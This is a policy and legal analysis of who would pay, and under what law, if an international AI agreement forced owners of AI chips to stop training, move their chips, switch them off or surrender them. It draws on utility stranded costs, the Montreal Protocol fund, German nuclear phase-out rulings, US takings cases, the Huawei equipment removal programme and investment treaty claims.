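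The deals have grown quickly. In October 2026 Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide $63 billion for more Anthropic chips, about $43.5 billion of it in senior debt, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Nvidia has announced a $500 billion plan for chip-backed lending. It has already put more than $170 billion at risk to support smaller cloud companies, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Nishball and colleagues forecast more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029, but that figure includes loans for buildings, and they sell advice to lenders, so the forecast deserves some scepticism.

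Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that bankers doubt chips can serve as long-term collateral and want stronger guarantees than Nvidia first offered. In some deals, Nvidia's initial guarantees covered no more than 25% of the chips' residual value. Zankore's banks had hoped to sell on parts of their loan by the end of October but still hadn't done so in December, even though Nvidia had promised to buy some of Zankore's unsold capacity for six years. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delay to unfinished contract terms and new US export controls.

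### Following one payment

Suppose the 100,000 B200s are in Indonesia, the special-purpose company is registered in Singapore, its banks are in Europe and the Gulf, and the developer renting the chips is American. The company borrowed $3 billion and its shareholders put in $1 billion. A year later it still owes about $2.5 billion. Indonesia then joins an agreement, takes the chips and pays the company that holds title to them.

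A secured loan normally gives the lenders first claim on any compensation, so the shareholders get only what is left:

| Paid to the title holder | Lenders get | Shareholders get | Debt left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.74 billion (resale value, free of contracts) | $2.5 billion | $2.24 billion | None |
| $3.33 billion (six-year book value) | $2.5 billion | $0.83 billion | None |
| $2.67 billion (three-year book value) | $2.5 billion | $0.17 billion | None |
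| $2 billion (resale value in a slump) | $2 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |

Switching between the two depreciation schedules doesn't change what the banks get but cuts the shareholders' share by four-fifths. In a slump, the banks lose $500 million unless somebody has guaranteed the loan. The guarantor could be a chipmaker that owns none of the hardware. In the $35 billion Anthropic deal, Broadcom must make up the shortfall on the senior loans if Anthropic stops paying rent and a sale of the chips doesn't raise enough. If a government took those chips before any debt had been repaid and paid $25 billion, Broadcom could owe $5 billion, and the holders of the unguaranteed debt would lose all $4.5 billion. But the guarantee covers missed rent followed by a sale, and lawyers could argue for years about whether it also covers a seizure.

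The developer gets nothing in any row of the table, although it may well lose the most. If similar chips rent for $6 an hour on the open market, the developer's contract saves it $3.40 an hour on each chip, or about $3 billion a year in total. The top row is particularly unfair to the developer because the shareholders would be compensated for that saving. Worse, some leases require rent even when the equipment can't be used. Under such a lease, the developer would owe another $2.3 billion a year for chips it no longer had, while the owner collected both rent and compensation.

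Under US case law, compensation could depend heavily on the wording of the contract. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation to suppliers who had a legal claim on unfinished boats it took over. In *Alamo Land & Cattle Co. v. Arizona* (1976), it held that a tenant can be compensated for a lease worth more than the rent. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company with a contract to buy steel below the market price got nothing when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

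A developer that leases particular machines looks like the tenant in *Alamo*, while one that buys computing hours from a cloud company looks like the buyer in *Omnia*. Anthropic does both. It could therefore have a claim to compensation for the chips in its special-purpose deals but not for identical chips it rents through Amazon, which seems hard to justify as policy. US law also doesn't settle who would be compensated for a cluster in Indonesia.

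The simplest fix is to value each chip once, as if it had no contracts attached, and divide that sum among everyone with a claim on the chip. The government could pay the money into a supervised account, as courts often do when several people claim the same property. The register of chips that the draft agreement requires would need to list lenders and tenants as well as serial numbers. Guarantors who had already paid the lenders could take over the lenders' claim, so that nobody was paid twice.

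This division would leave out other losses. The data centre's landlord would lose a tenant, and Indonesia would lose tax revenue and electricity sales. Indonesia would also pay the compensation, most of which would go to foreign banks.

### Utilities could send the bill to their customers

American power companies faced a similar question in the 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities had built expensive plants, many of them nuclear, while they were monopolies. State regulators had approved the spending and set prices that would recover it over several decades. If customers could buy cheaper power elsewhere, the utilities would not get that money back.

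Most states that restructured let utilities recover these stranded costs through a charge on everyone who used the local wires. Customers who switched to a new supplier still had to pay it, and few could avoid it without leaving the area or generating their own power.

California passed its law in 1996. Common estimates of its utilities' stranded costs ranged from $20 billion to $30 billion. The state froze electricity prices, and the utilities kept the difference between the frozen price and their actual costs until they had recovered their stranded costs or the transition period ended in 2002. Households and small businesses got an immediate 10% price cut, which the utilities financed by issuing about $6 billion of bonds in late 1997. The same customers then repaid the bonds over ten years through a separate charge on their bills.

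Investors accepted low interest on the bonds because the charge was reliable. California promised not to reduce it, and the utilities adjusted it regularly so it always covered the payments. Repaying $1 billion over ten years costs about $163 million a year at 10% interest, but only about $136 million at 6%.

The price freeze worked much less well because it depended on wholesale power staying cheap, and in 2000 the price soared. The utilities had to buy electricity for far more than they could charge, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. A scheme that pays chip owners out of the margin on permitted computing could fail the same way if costs rose or rents fell.

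Chip owners have no such captive customers. A company that dislikes Microsoft's prices can rent from Google or CoreWeave, or from a data centre in a country outside the agreement. Some customers have signed five-year contracts, but these cover only the chips they rent and eventually end.

Chip owners also have a weaker moral claim than utilities. Utilities had a duty to serve everyone in their area, and regulators limited their profits. In return, they expected to recover any spending regulators had approved. But in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to stop utilities from charging customers for nuclear plants they had planned but never finished. No regulator told Meta to buy chips or limited what it could earn from them, and no law promised to return its money.

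### How rich countries paid to close chemical plants

The Montreal Protocol offers one model for paying across borders. Developing countries were reluctant to give up ozone-depleting chemicals that richer countries had used for decades, so in 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund. Developed countries contribute roughly in proportion to their share of the United Nations budget, and the United States pays the most. The fund has raised about $5 billion since 1991. Contributors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money.

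The fund pays "incremental costs", the extra costs a country incurs by complying with the treaty. For factories that made CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosols, these included the profits lost by closing early. Recipient governments and the committee negotiated a total for each country. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million to end production of about 45,000 tonnes a year, and India $82 million to end about 22,600 tonnes. That is about $3,300 per tonne of annual production for China and $3,600 for India. The governments then divided the money among their producers.

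Both countries got the money in yearly instalments, and each instalment depended on keeping production below that year's limit. The World Bank ran the programmes and sent auditors to the factories. They compared each factory's recorded output with its purchases of raw materials, since making a tonne of CFCs takes a fairly predictable amount of carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. They also checked sales and stocks, and when a production line closed, they confirmed that workers had dismantled or destroyed its key equipment. China finished in 2007, ahead of the treaty deadline of 2010.

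Inspections of known factories did not reveal new ones. Scientists measuring the air in South Korea and Japan detected a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, from about 2013, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public. Chips give off nothing that a distant monitoring station could detect, so inspectors would have to rely on power use, purchase records and informants.

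Two of the fund's rules would be worth copying. First, it doesn't pay for production capacity installed after July 1995, and a chip scheme needs a similar cut-off date. Second, it reduces its payment for a factory in proportion to any share owned by a multinational from a developed country. Under that rule, a cluster in Indonesia owned entirely by Microsoft would get nothing, and one like Zankore would get only part of its claim.

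Some of India's CFC factories could use the same equipment to make HCFC-22, a less harmful refrigerant that was still legal, and they kept operating after being paid to stop making CFCs. When the parties later agreed to phase out HCFC-22, they argued over whether such factories could be paid again. A chip owner that is paid to give up training but keeps selling inference could likewise ask for a second payment if a later agreement banned inference, so negotiators should specify in the first settlement whether it is final.

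### Four ways to divide the cost

The Multilateral Fund is tiny compared with the cost of the world's AI chips. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the global stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $620 billion, more than a hundred times what the fund has ever raised. This overstates the likely bill, because newer chips deliver the same capacity for less money and most chips would stay in use. But even a tenth of that sum would far exceed any existing environmental fund.

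Governments could divide the bill in at least four ways:

| Who pays | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Each state pays its own companies | Countries with few chip owners | US taxpayers; owners from poor or unwilling states |
| The state where the chips are pays | The owners' home countries | Small countries with large data centres |
| A common fund | Countries with many chip owners | Contributors with few chips |
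| A levy on permitted computing | Taxpayers | AI customers and the owners of chips still in use |

If each country compensated its own companies, the United States would pay the most and decide how generous to be. That seems reasonable for the hyperscalers, whose profits and taxes mostly benefit the United States, though many taxpayers would object to paying such rich companies. The scheme would not work for special-purpose companies, which can register almost anywhere. If one country paid book value and another paid market value, owners would move their registrations to get the higher payment. Governments could prevent this by deciding which country pays based on who the ultimate shareholders were on a date before the announcement.

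Making the host state pay fits the usual legal position, since the government that gives the order normally owes compensation, and foreign owners may have treaty claims against it. But the amounts could be ruinous. Indonesia would owe billions of dollars for a single cluster of 100,000 chips. A small country facing a bill like that would do better to stay out of the agreement, though the other members want it to join.

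A common fund would be less fair than it sounds. Suppose members contributed $100 billion in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, of which the United States pays 22% and China 20%. If the fund paid owners in proportion to their computing capacity, the five hyperscalers would receive $71 billion. The United States would contribute only $22 billion, so at least $49 billion would flow from the rest of the world to five of the largest American companies. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's capacity, so it would pay about twice what its chip owners received. The United States would surely refuse to pay for the smuggled chips in China's total. The Montreal fund worked because it moved money from rich countries to poorer ones, and this one would mostly do the opposite.

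A smaller fund would make more sense. It could pay to move and house the chips of universities and start-ups in poorer member countries, and cover part of the cost of inspecting them. It could also lend to host governments that had to pay foreign owners at once. Excluding hyperscalers would keep the total manageable and direct the money to the clusters that are hardest for inspectors to find.

The levy is the closest equivalent to a utility's charge on its customers. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025. A levy of 10 cents an hour on each would raise about $14 billion a year and add about 3% to the rent of an H100 at November 2026 prices. If investors trusted the levy to last ten years, governments could borrow about $108 billion against it at 5% interest.

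Hyperscalers would pay most of this levy because they own most of the chips, and they would pass some of it on to customers. If the agreement made chips scarce and raised rents, the levy would transfer part of the gain from owners who could keep operating to those who couldn't. That is fairer than asking taxpayers to compensate the owners who had to stop while the others grow richer.

Nearly every country with large data centres would have to take part in collecting a tax on chips, or customers would rent untaxed chips elsewhere. Investors in California's bonds could also count on people to keep using electricity. If inspectors ordered chips shut off, the tax revenue would stop just when more owners needed compensation. Investors would therefore want governments to guarantee any bonds repaid from the tax, so taxpayers would still bear the risk of a general shutdown.

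## Does a security motive remove the duty to pay?

A government could argue that it owes no compensation for a measure that protects lives. But the stated purpose of Germany's nuclear phase-out was to protect people from a reactor accident, and Germany still had to pay some of the plant owners.

American courts have required payment for some security measures and refused it for others. In both countries, the outcome depends mostly on what the government does to the property. If it takes chips for its own use, it will almost certainly have to pay for them, even in a war. If it only bans some uses of the chips, it often won't have to pay, even without a security motive.

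### Why Germany had to pay nuclear operators

Germany's 2002 phase-out law gave each nuclear plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate, but no closing date. In late 2010 a new government raised these allowances by an average of 12 years' production per plant. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The German environment ministry announced a moratorium within days, and by the end of July parliament had cancelled the extra allowances and given every plant a fixed closing date.

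Several operators complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. According to the court's summary of its judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the closures were not an expropriation, which would have automatically required compensation under the constitution. A state expropriates property only if it acquires the property for itself or somebody else, and Germany had acquired nothing and had only restricted what the owners could do with their plants. Such restrictions usually need no compensation, but they must be proportionate, treat owners equally and respect legitimate expectations. Sometimes a law can meet these requirements only by offering owners something in return.

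The court therefore went through the losses separately:

| Loss | Did the owners have a claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra allowances from 2010 | No | Parliament had granted them as a policy choice, and the owners had done nothing to earn them |
| 2002 allowances that two owners could no longer use up | Yes | They were compensation for the original phase-out, and competitors could use all of theirs |
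| Investments made because of the 2010 extension | Yes | Parliament had encouraged them and then changed its mind |

The loss in the top row was about 12 years of output per plant, and the owners got nothing for it. For the unused 2002 allowances, Germany could pay cash, let plants run longer or find some other settlement. The court pointed out that parliament could have avoided most of this problem by staggering the closing dates differently.

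The claim for wasted investments depended on whether owners had relied on the extension. The court protected only money they spent in the 98 days between the extension on 8 December 2010 and the ministry's notice on 16 March 2011. E.ON, one of the operators, said it had invested several hundred million euros because of the extension and that the reversal had made those investments worthless.

The court was otherwise generous to the government. It allowed parliament to react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger. The court reasoned that, with a high-risk technology, an event can matter because it makes the public more aware of a risk experts already knew about. An AI agreement could easily follow a similarly frightening incident.

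Parliament had until mid-2018 to fix the law, but its attempt failed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) gives two main reasons. First, the new law had never come into force, because the European Commission had to approve it or say in a binding way that it didn't need approval, and the government had received only an informal letter. Second, the compensation rule was unfair. Before claiming, owners had to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors on "adequate" terms without knowing which terms would count as adequate, so they had to either accept a possibly bad offer or risk getting nothing.

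A settlement ended the dispute in 2021, ten years after the law that caused it, and also resolved Vattenfall's separate treaty claim. The dispute did not delay the phase-out. As Clean Energy Wire noted after the second ruling, the court had objected only to the compensation rules, not to the exit or its timetable.

A chip law could easily repeat the 2018 mistake. Suppose it required owners to look for an approved buyer in another member country before asking the government for money. If an owner's B200s are worth $47,400 each and the only approved buyer offers $35,000, the owner would need to know whether refusing that offer forfeits the claim to compensation.

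Chip owners that belong to foreign governments would also face an obstacle in Germany, where state-owned companies normally can't invoke the constitutional right to property. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) makes an exception for Vattenfall because it is owned by another EU member state, Sweden, and the German constitution is open to European law. A data-centre company owned by a Gulf state could not use that argument.

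### Could chip buyers show the same reliance?

Chip buyers have had ample public warning that AI could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues collect some of the warnings, many of them from the buyers themselves. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

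These warnings would embarrass a company whose own chief executive had made them, but they may matter less legally than they seem to. People had been warning about nuclear reactors for decades before 2010, and the operators knew it. The German court still protected the operators' investments, because parliament had just allowed them to run the plants for longer.

In a similar US case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when regulators used and disclosed the safety data it had submitted. From 1972 to 1978 a statute had expressly guaranteed that such data would stay confidential. The Supreme Court held that the company could have a claim for data submitted in those years, but not for data submitted before or after.

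So chip owners would need to show that the government promised them something, and so far it has mostly just encouraged them. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for building data centres quickly, which surely influenced investors, but it gave nobody a right to train models of any size. The German court said that the constitution generally doesn't protect investors against changes to the general rules of economic life, and a plan to speed up building permits looks like part of those rules. A company would have a better claim if the government had leased it land specifically for a training cluster, or had licensed a particular training run and then cancelled the licence.

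The German cut-off would also exclude late buyers. Protection ended with the ministry's notice, more than four months before parliament changed the law. If a president announced on television that the United States had agreed to ban large training runs, anyone who ordered chips the next day would have little reason to rely on the existing law. A buyer who had signed a binding purchase contract the week before but hadn't yet paid should still qualify, because they were already committed when the announcement came.

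Owners who bought chips for inference wouldn't need to show reliance as long as inference stayed legal, because they could still use the chips for that purpose.

### When the US government takes possession

American law most clearly requires payment when the government takes property and uses it. In May 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It flew the American flag at each mine, put up signs reading "United States Property!" and made the managers work as its agents. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking, although the country had been at war and the company had its mine back within six months. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 during the seizure but was awarded only $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the lower court attributed to the government's management.

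The same rule covers movable goods. To keep raisin prices high, a federal programme required growers to hand over part of their crop. The government sold the raisins or gave them away, and returned any remaining profit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, summarised in Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. The government also couldn't make the handover a condition of selling the rest of the crop, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). By the same reasoning, a government couldn't demand a tenth of a company's chips in exchange for permission to sell inference on the others.

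### When it only restricts use or sale

The result changes when the owner keeps the property. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered America's gold mines to close within 60 days, hoping that the miners and their equipment would move to copper mines, which the war effort needed more. It exempted the smallest mines, much as the draft AI agreement exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. The closures lasted until June 1945, but fewer miners than hoped moved to the mines that needed them. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines and had no use for the gold. The Court added that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant compared with the loss of life in war.

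Even in peacetime, a government may not owe owners compensation for a ban. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in old artefacts containing eagle feathers challenged a federal ban on selling the feathers, which covered even those acquired legally before the birds were protected. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the traders because they could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. It also called lost future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim, because courts are not especially good at predicting profits.

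The reason for banning the sale of old feathers also applies to chips. Nobody can reliably tell an old feather from a new one, so a legal market in old feathers would help people sell feathers from newly killed birds. An appeals court repeated this rationale in a later eagle-feather case (the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *United States v. Timothy P. Kornwolf* reproduces the passage). Without a register, inspectors would similarly struggle to tell a legally bought chip from a smuggled one.

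Owners have the weakest claim to compensation when their business depends on a permit. In 1994 President Clinton banned arms imports from China, and the government revoked permits it had already issued. In *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Federal Circuit rejected the importers' claim for compensation because they had known that the government could withdraw the permits at any time, and so had no property right in the sales they expected to make. In *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States* (2004), the same court, which hears most appeals about takings by the federal government, ruled against a fishing company whose permits Congress had cancelled (Environmental Law Reporter). If governments start to license large training runs, they will probably be able to revoke those licences without paying compensation.

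More recent rulings concern bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In December 2018 the federal government decided that they counted as machine guns, which were already illegal for most people, and gave owners about 90 days to destroy them or hand them in without compensation. The Federal Circuit rejected the owners' claims in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), reasoning that the older ban on machine guns had always limited their property rights. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that bump stocks weren't machine guns and struck down the rule. *McCutchen* would be of limited help to a government defending against chip owners' claims, because no existing statute bans large AI clusters.

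### When it destroys property

Owners can go unpaid even when the government destroys their property. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, American soldiers blew up oil terminals belonging to Caltex and other companies. After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this refusal in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), because the army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from an enemy about to capture them and had not taken them for its own use. The Court compared this to pulling down houses to stop a fire. Two justices dissented, arguing that when the government sacrifices one person's property to help win a war, the public should bear the loss.

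In a peacetime example, Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to apple trees, and paid nothing for the cedars. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) because the state had to choose between two kinds of property and could prefer the more valuable one.

### Applying the cases to chips

The table gives the likely results for each measure in a US court, if Congress passed no compensation law.

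| Measure | Would the government have to pay? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Perhaps a little | Who owns the equipment, and whether access is a condition of a licence |
| Moving chips to another building | Uncertain | How much control the owner keeps |
| Ban on large training runs | Probably not | Whether the chips still have valuable uses |
| Order to switch chips off | Uncertain | How long it lasts |
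| Compulsory purchase | Yes | Market value |
| Planned destruction | Uncertain, but quite likely | Whether the chips themselves are dangerous |
| Destruction in an emergency | Probably not | How close the danger is |

If the government bolted its own monitoring cameras to the wall of a data centre, the owner could claim compensation. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable company's wires and small metal boxes on her building. The usual payment under the state's scheme was $1. The Court suggested that the answer might differ if the landlord owned the equipment, so a careful law would require data-centre owners to buy the cameras themselves.

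Inspections raise a similar issue. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. But it made an exception for reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence, which should cover most monitoring. The draft agreement may go beyond that exception, because it requires inspectors representing both the United States and China to be present before a medium-sized training run can start. An American company could argue that it never expected to have to admit Chinese officials as a condition of doing business.

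An order to move chips falls between the raisin and eagle-feather cases. A university that sends its 64 H100s to a secure facility loses physical possession but keeps title and can run permitted work remotely. If it can still do nearly everything it did before, a court might treat the order as a storage rule, like those for explosives. If the facility's operator decides who uses the chips and when, the university's position would look much more like the raisin grower's.

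The government's position is strongest for a training ban, because the owner keeps the chips and can still sell inference. That is a far better remaining use than the one in Andrus v. Allard, where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artifacts made with eagle feathers and noted that the owners might still charge admission to exhibit them.

An order to switch chips off resembles the gold-mine order, but the comparison makes the government's case look stronger than it is. After 33 months of closure, a gold mine still holds its gold. Over the same period, a chip uses up almost half of a six-year accounting life and loses most of its best earning years. Owners could fairly argue that a shutdown of that length, though temporary for a mine, is nearly permanent for a chip. However, the Supreme Court remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a land case, that owners of movable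 goods should expect that new regulation might make their goods worthless.

Whether the government must pay for chips it plans to destroy is the least settled question. Virginia could destroy the cedars without paying for them because the trees spread the disease. A chip running an old model to answer customers' questions is harmless, and if inspectors can check what it is doing, destroying it goes further than necessary. The government has a stronger case for not paying if monitoring fails.

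### An agreement is not a war

Chip owners would argue that the two decisions most favourable to the government, on the gold mines and the oil terminals, both arose from the Second World War. The army in Manila had only a few days to act. The draft AI agreement gives countries 120 days to consolidate their chips, and negotiating it would take far longer, so a government would have time to set up a compensation fund. The agreement's restrictions could also last for decades, while the Court stressed that the restrictions on the gold mines were temporary.

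The absence of a war seems to help owners in cases of planned destruction and long shutdowns, where the government would badly need the wartime cases. It doesn't help them much with a training ban, because restrictions on use can go uncompensated in peacetime too. The traders in *Andrus v. Allard* lost in peacetime, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote that an earlier ban on selling beer deserved no special weight for having been passed under the war power.

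Courts have also been lenient in deciding when a war ends. Congress passed the Wartime Prohibition Act ten days after the 1918 armistice, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), noting that distillers had more than seven months to sell their whiskey.

A single cluster could pose a danger as immediate as the Japanese army did. If authorities found a large cluster in the middle of a banned run and could stop it only by destroying the chips, the owner would probably get nothing. That reasoning doesn't extend to thousands of owners who have registered their chips and obeyed the rules.

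A treaty would not cancel the constitutional duty to pay either. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into private chemical plants, Congress expressly let companies sue the federal government if those inspectors took their property. As a peacetime security agreement with intrusive inspections, the convention is a better model for an AI agreement than the demolition in Manila.

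If the United States bombed a foreign owner's data centre abroad, the owner would have little hope of winning compensation in American courts. After US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, the owners claimed at least $50 million. The Federal Circuit dismissed the case in 2004 because it would not review the president's decision to treat the factory as enemy property.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

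Governments have already ordered companies to give up expensive computing hardware for security reasons. Several countries fear that China could use network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE to spy on calls or shut networks down. Operators had bought this equipment legally, and it worked.

The United States decided to pay. A 2020 law required carriers that received certain federal subsidies to remove the equipment, and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to reimburse smaller ones. Carriers with more than ten million customers get nothing. The programme pays for removing and destroying the old equipment and buying comparable replacements, so a carrier can end up with a newer network.

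Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion. For years it could offer the carriers at the front of the queue only about 40 cents for each approved dollar. Some stopped work because they couldn't pay the rest, and the FCC repeatedly extended their deadlines, so equipment that the government considered a threat stayed in use. In December 2024, four years after providing the first instalment, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from auctions of radio spectrum.

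Paying for replacement capacity is an expensive way to compensate chip owners. At mid-2025 prices, a university's 64 H100s cost about $2 million. Renting the same capacity around the clock, at the November 2026 rate of $3.10 an hour per chip, would cost about $1.7 million a year. A government that promised to replace the lost capacity for three years would pay more than twice what the chips originally cost. This could still be worth it for a few universities, which want computing time more than cash.

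The European Union is trying to do without such a fund. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would give mobile operators 36 months to phase out equipment from high-risk suppliers. The Commission estimated that this would cost operators €3.4–4.3 billion a year, or about €10–13 billion over the three years, according to *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huizhao Huang, 2026). A study for seven groups of operators, including Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, put the total cost at €30–40 billion.

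| Part of the network | Operators' estimate | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | €16–22 billion | €10–13 billion |
| Links between sites | €9–12 billion | Not assessed |
| Fixed broadband | Up to €5 billion | Not assessed |

Most of the disagreement is about scope. The midpoints of the two totals differ by roughly €23 billion, and about two-thirds of that comes from parts of the network that the Commission left out. The rest is a real disagreement about mobile networks, where the operators' midpoint is about 65% higher than the Commission's. The operators stand to gain from a high estimate, but they also have the internal data. Estimates for an AI agreement would probably diverge in the same way, with the government counting chips and the owners adding buildings, networking and cancelled contracts.

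Both estimates treat the expense as the operators' own, and they would presumably try to pass it on to their customers. The proposal has not yet become law. EU governments now want the deadline to be more flexible, depending on the security risk, the state of each network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. So the United States paid too little at first and got delays, while the EU offered time instead of money and is under pressure to offer more time. (Huawei has its own complaint, which it has taken to arbitration against Sweden.)

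A phone network can keep carrying calls while its owner gradually replaces suspect equipment. An AI agreement could not allow such a gradual replacement, because a large cluster could break the training limit within hours.

### Export controls

Chip companies have already lost billions of dollars to a security measure without compensation. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the limits the United States set in 2023 on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the government said that exporting the H20 there would also require a licence. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and components it had agreed to buy. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on a similar chip. A few months later the government agreed to license such sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

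Nvidia's complaint resembles that of the German nuclear operators, who also spent money to fit a rule that the government soon changed. But under the reasoning in *B-West*, Nvidia would almost certainly have lost. The Federal Circuit quoted an 1870 Supreme Court opinion observing that an embargo can make valuable property almost worthless and that nobody had ever considered this a taking. Exporters of sensitive technology know that they need the government's permission and that the government can change its mind.

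This precedent would be a weak argument for refusing compensation under a domestic training ban. Americans have never needed a licence to own a data centre or train a model, so a court would see a stronger legitimate expectation that they could continue. The precedent fits much better if an agreement bans chip sales to non-members. An owner who had hoped to sell old chips abroad would lose that market, and the chips' price would probably fall, but the government would owe nothing.

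### Paying for speed

These rules give governments a bad incentive, because in both Germany and the United States banning the use of an asset is usually cheaper than buying it. A government that did only what the law requires might therefore order chips switched off, pay nothing and leave them with owners who have a strong reason to sell them to a smuggler. Buying the chips would cost more but be much safer.

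Governments sometimes pay, or make concessions, when they probably don't have to. Congress softened the 1994 arms embargo by letting in shipments that were already in port, in bonded warehouses or on their way. It also reimbursed rural telephone companies, though no court had ordered it to. A clear right to compensation also makes a measure harder to block in court. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts have no reason to block a taking if the owner can get compensation afterwards. Owners could still ask a judge to stop a chip order on other grounds, such as that Congress had never authorised it.

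The doubtful cases are therefore good candidates for a quick settlement. Suppose a government wants to destroy a fleet of 100,000 B200s worth $4.74 billion, and both sides think the owner has a 30% chance of winning full compensation after several years in court. The claim is then worth about $1.4 billion before legal fees and interest, so an offer of $1.5 billion for handing over the chips within a week would suit both sides. If the owner's chance were 90%, as it might be for a compulsory purchase, the claim would be worth about $4.3 billion. The security motive thus lowers the settlement price for destruction but hardly affects it for a compulsory purchase.

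The offer should expire quickly. An owner who missed the deadline would lose the early payment but keep the right to sue. This would give owners a reason to hurry without putting any court award at risk. The money would have to be in the fund before the offer went out, or the owners would wait, as the rural carriers did.

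## Could foreign owners win under investment treaties?

A foreign chip owner who loses in the host country's courts may still be able to take the state to an international tribunal under an investment treaty. More than 2,000 such treaties are in force. For example, a data-centre company owned by a Gulf state would struggle to invoke the German constitution but might be able to use Germany's treaty with that state.

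Energy companies have brought treaty claims worth billions over phase-outs in Germany, the Netherlands and Canada. None of those tribunals decided whether the phase-out broke a treaty. The claims are also a poor guide to chips because many chip owners have no treaty to use. For those who do, the outcome could depend on the wording of the treaty's security provisions.

### How a claim works

The host state consents to arbitration in the treaty, so an investor doesn't need the state's further permission to start a case. Huawei followed the usual steps in its case against Sweden. It sent a notice of dispute on 31 December 2020, negotiated without success, and filed its claim in January 2022 at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

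A panel of three arbitrators then decides whether the treaty covers the investor and the dispute (jurisdiction), whether the state broke the treaty (the merits) and, if so, how much it owes. More than 150 countries have promised to enforce ICSID's money awards as if they were final judgments of their own courts.

Investors mostly rely on two grounds. One is expropriation, which is direct if the state takes the property and indirect if the owner keeps the title but loses nearly all the property's value. Treaties generally allow expropriation for a public purpose if the state doesn't discriminate and pays market value. A compulsory purchase of chips would clearly count, so the parties would argue about the price. A ban on large training runs probably wouldn't count, because the owner could still sell inference, but an order to switch the chips off for several years might.

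Foreign owners could also claim that the state breached its duty of "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals have found breaches where a state broke a specific promise, acted arbitrarily or gave the investor no proper hearing. This ground is vaguer than expropriation, and investors win on it more often. Many treaties also forbid states from treating foreign investors worse than domestic ones in similar circumstances.

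### The claims over nuclear and coal plants

Sweden's Vattenfall filed a claim against Germany in 2012 over its nuclear phase-out, reportedly seeking just under €4.7 billion (Greentech Media, *Germany Settles Nuclear Phase-Out Legal Disputes for $2.9B*). The case was still open in March 2021, when Germany settled with all four nuclear operators. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, and all four agreed to drop their legal actions (World Nuclear News, *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*).

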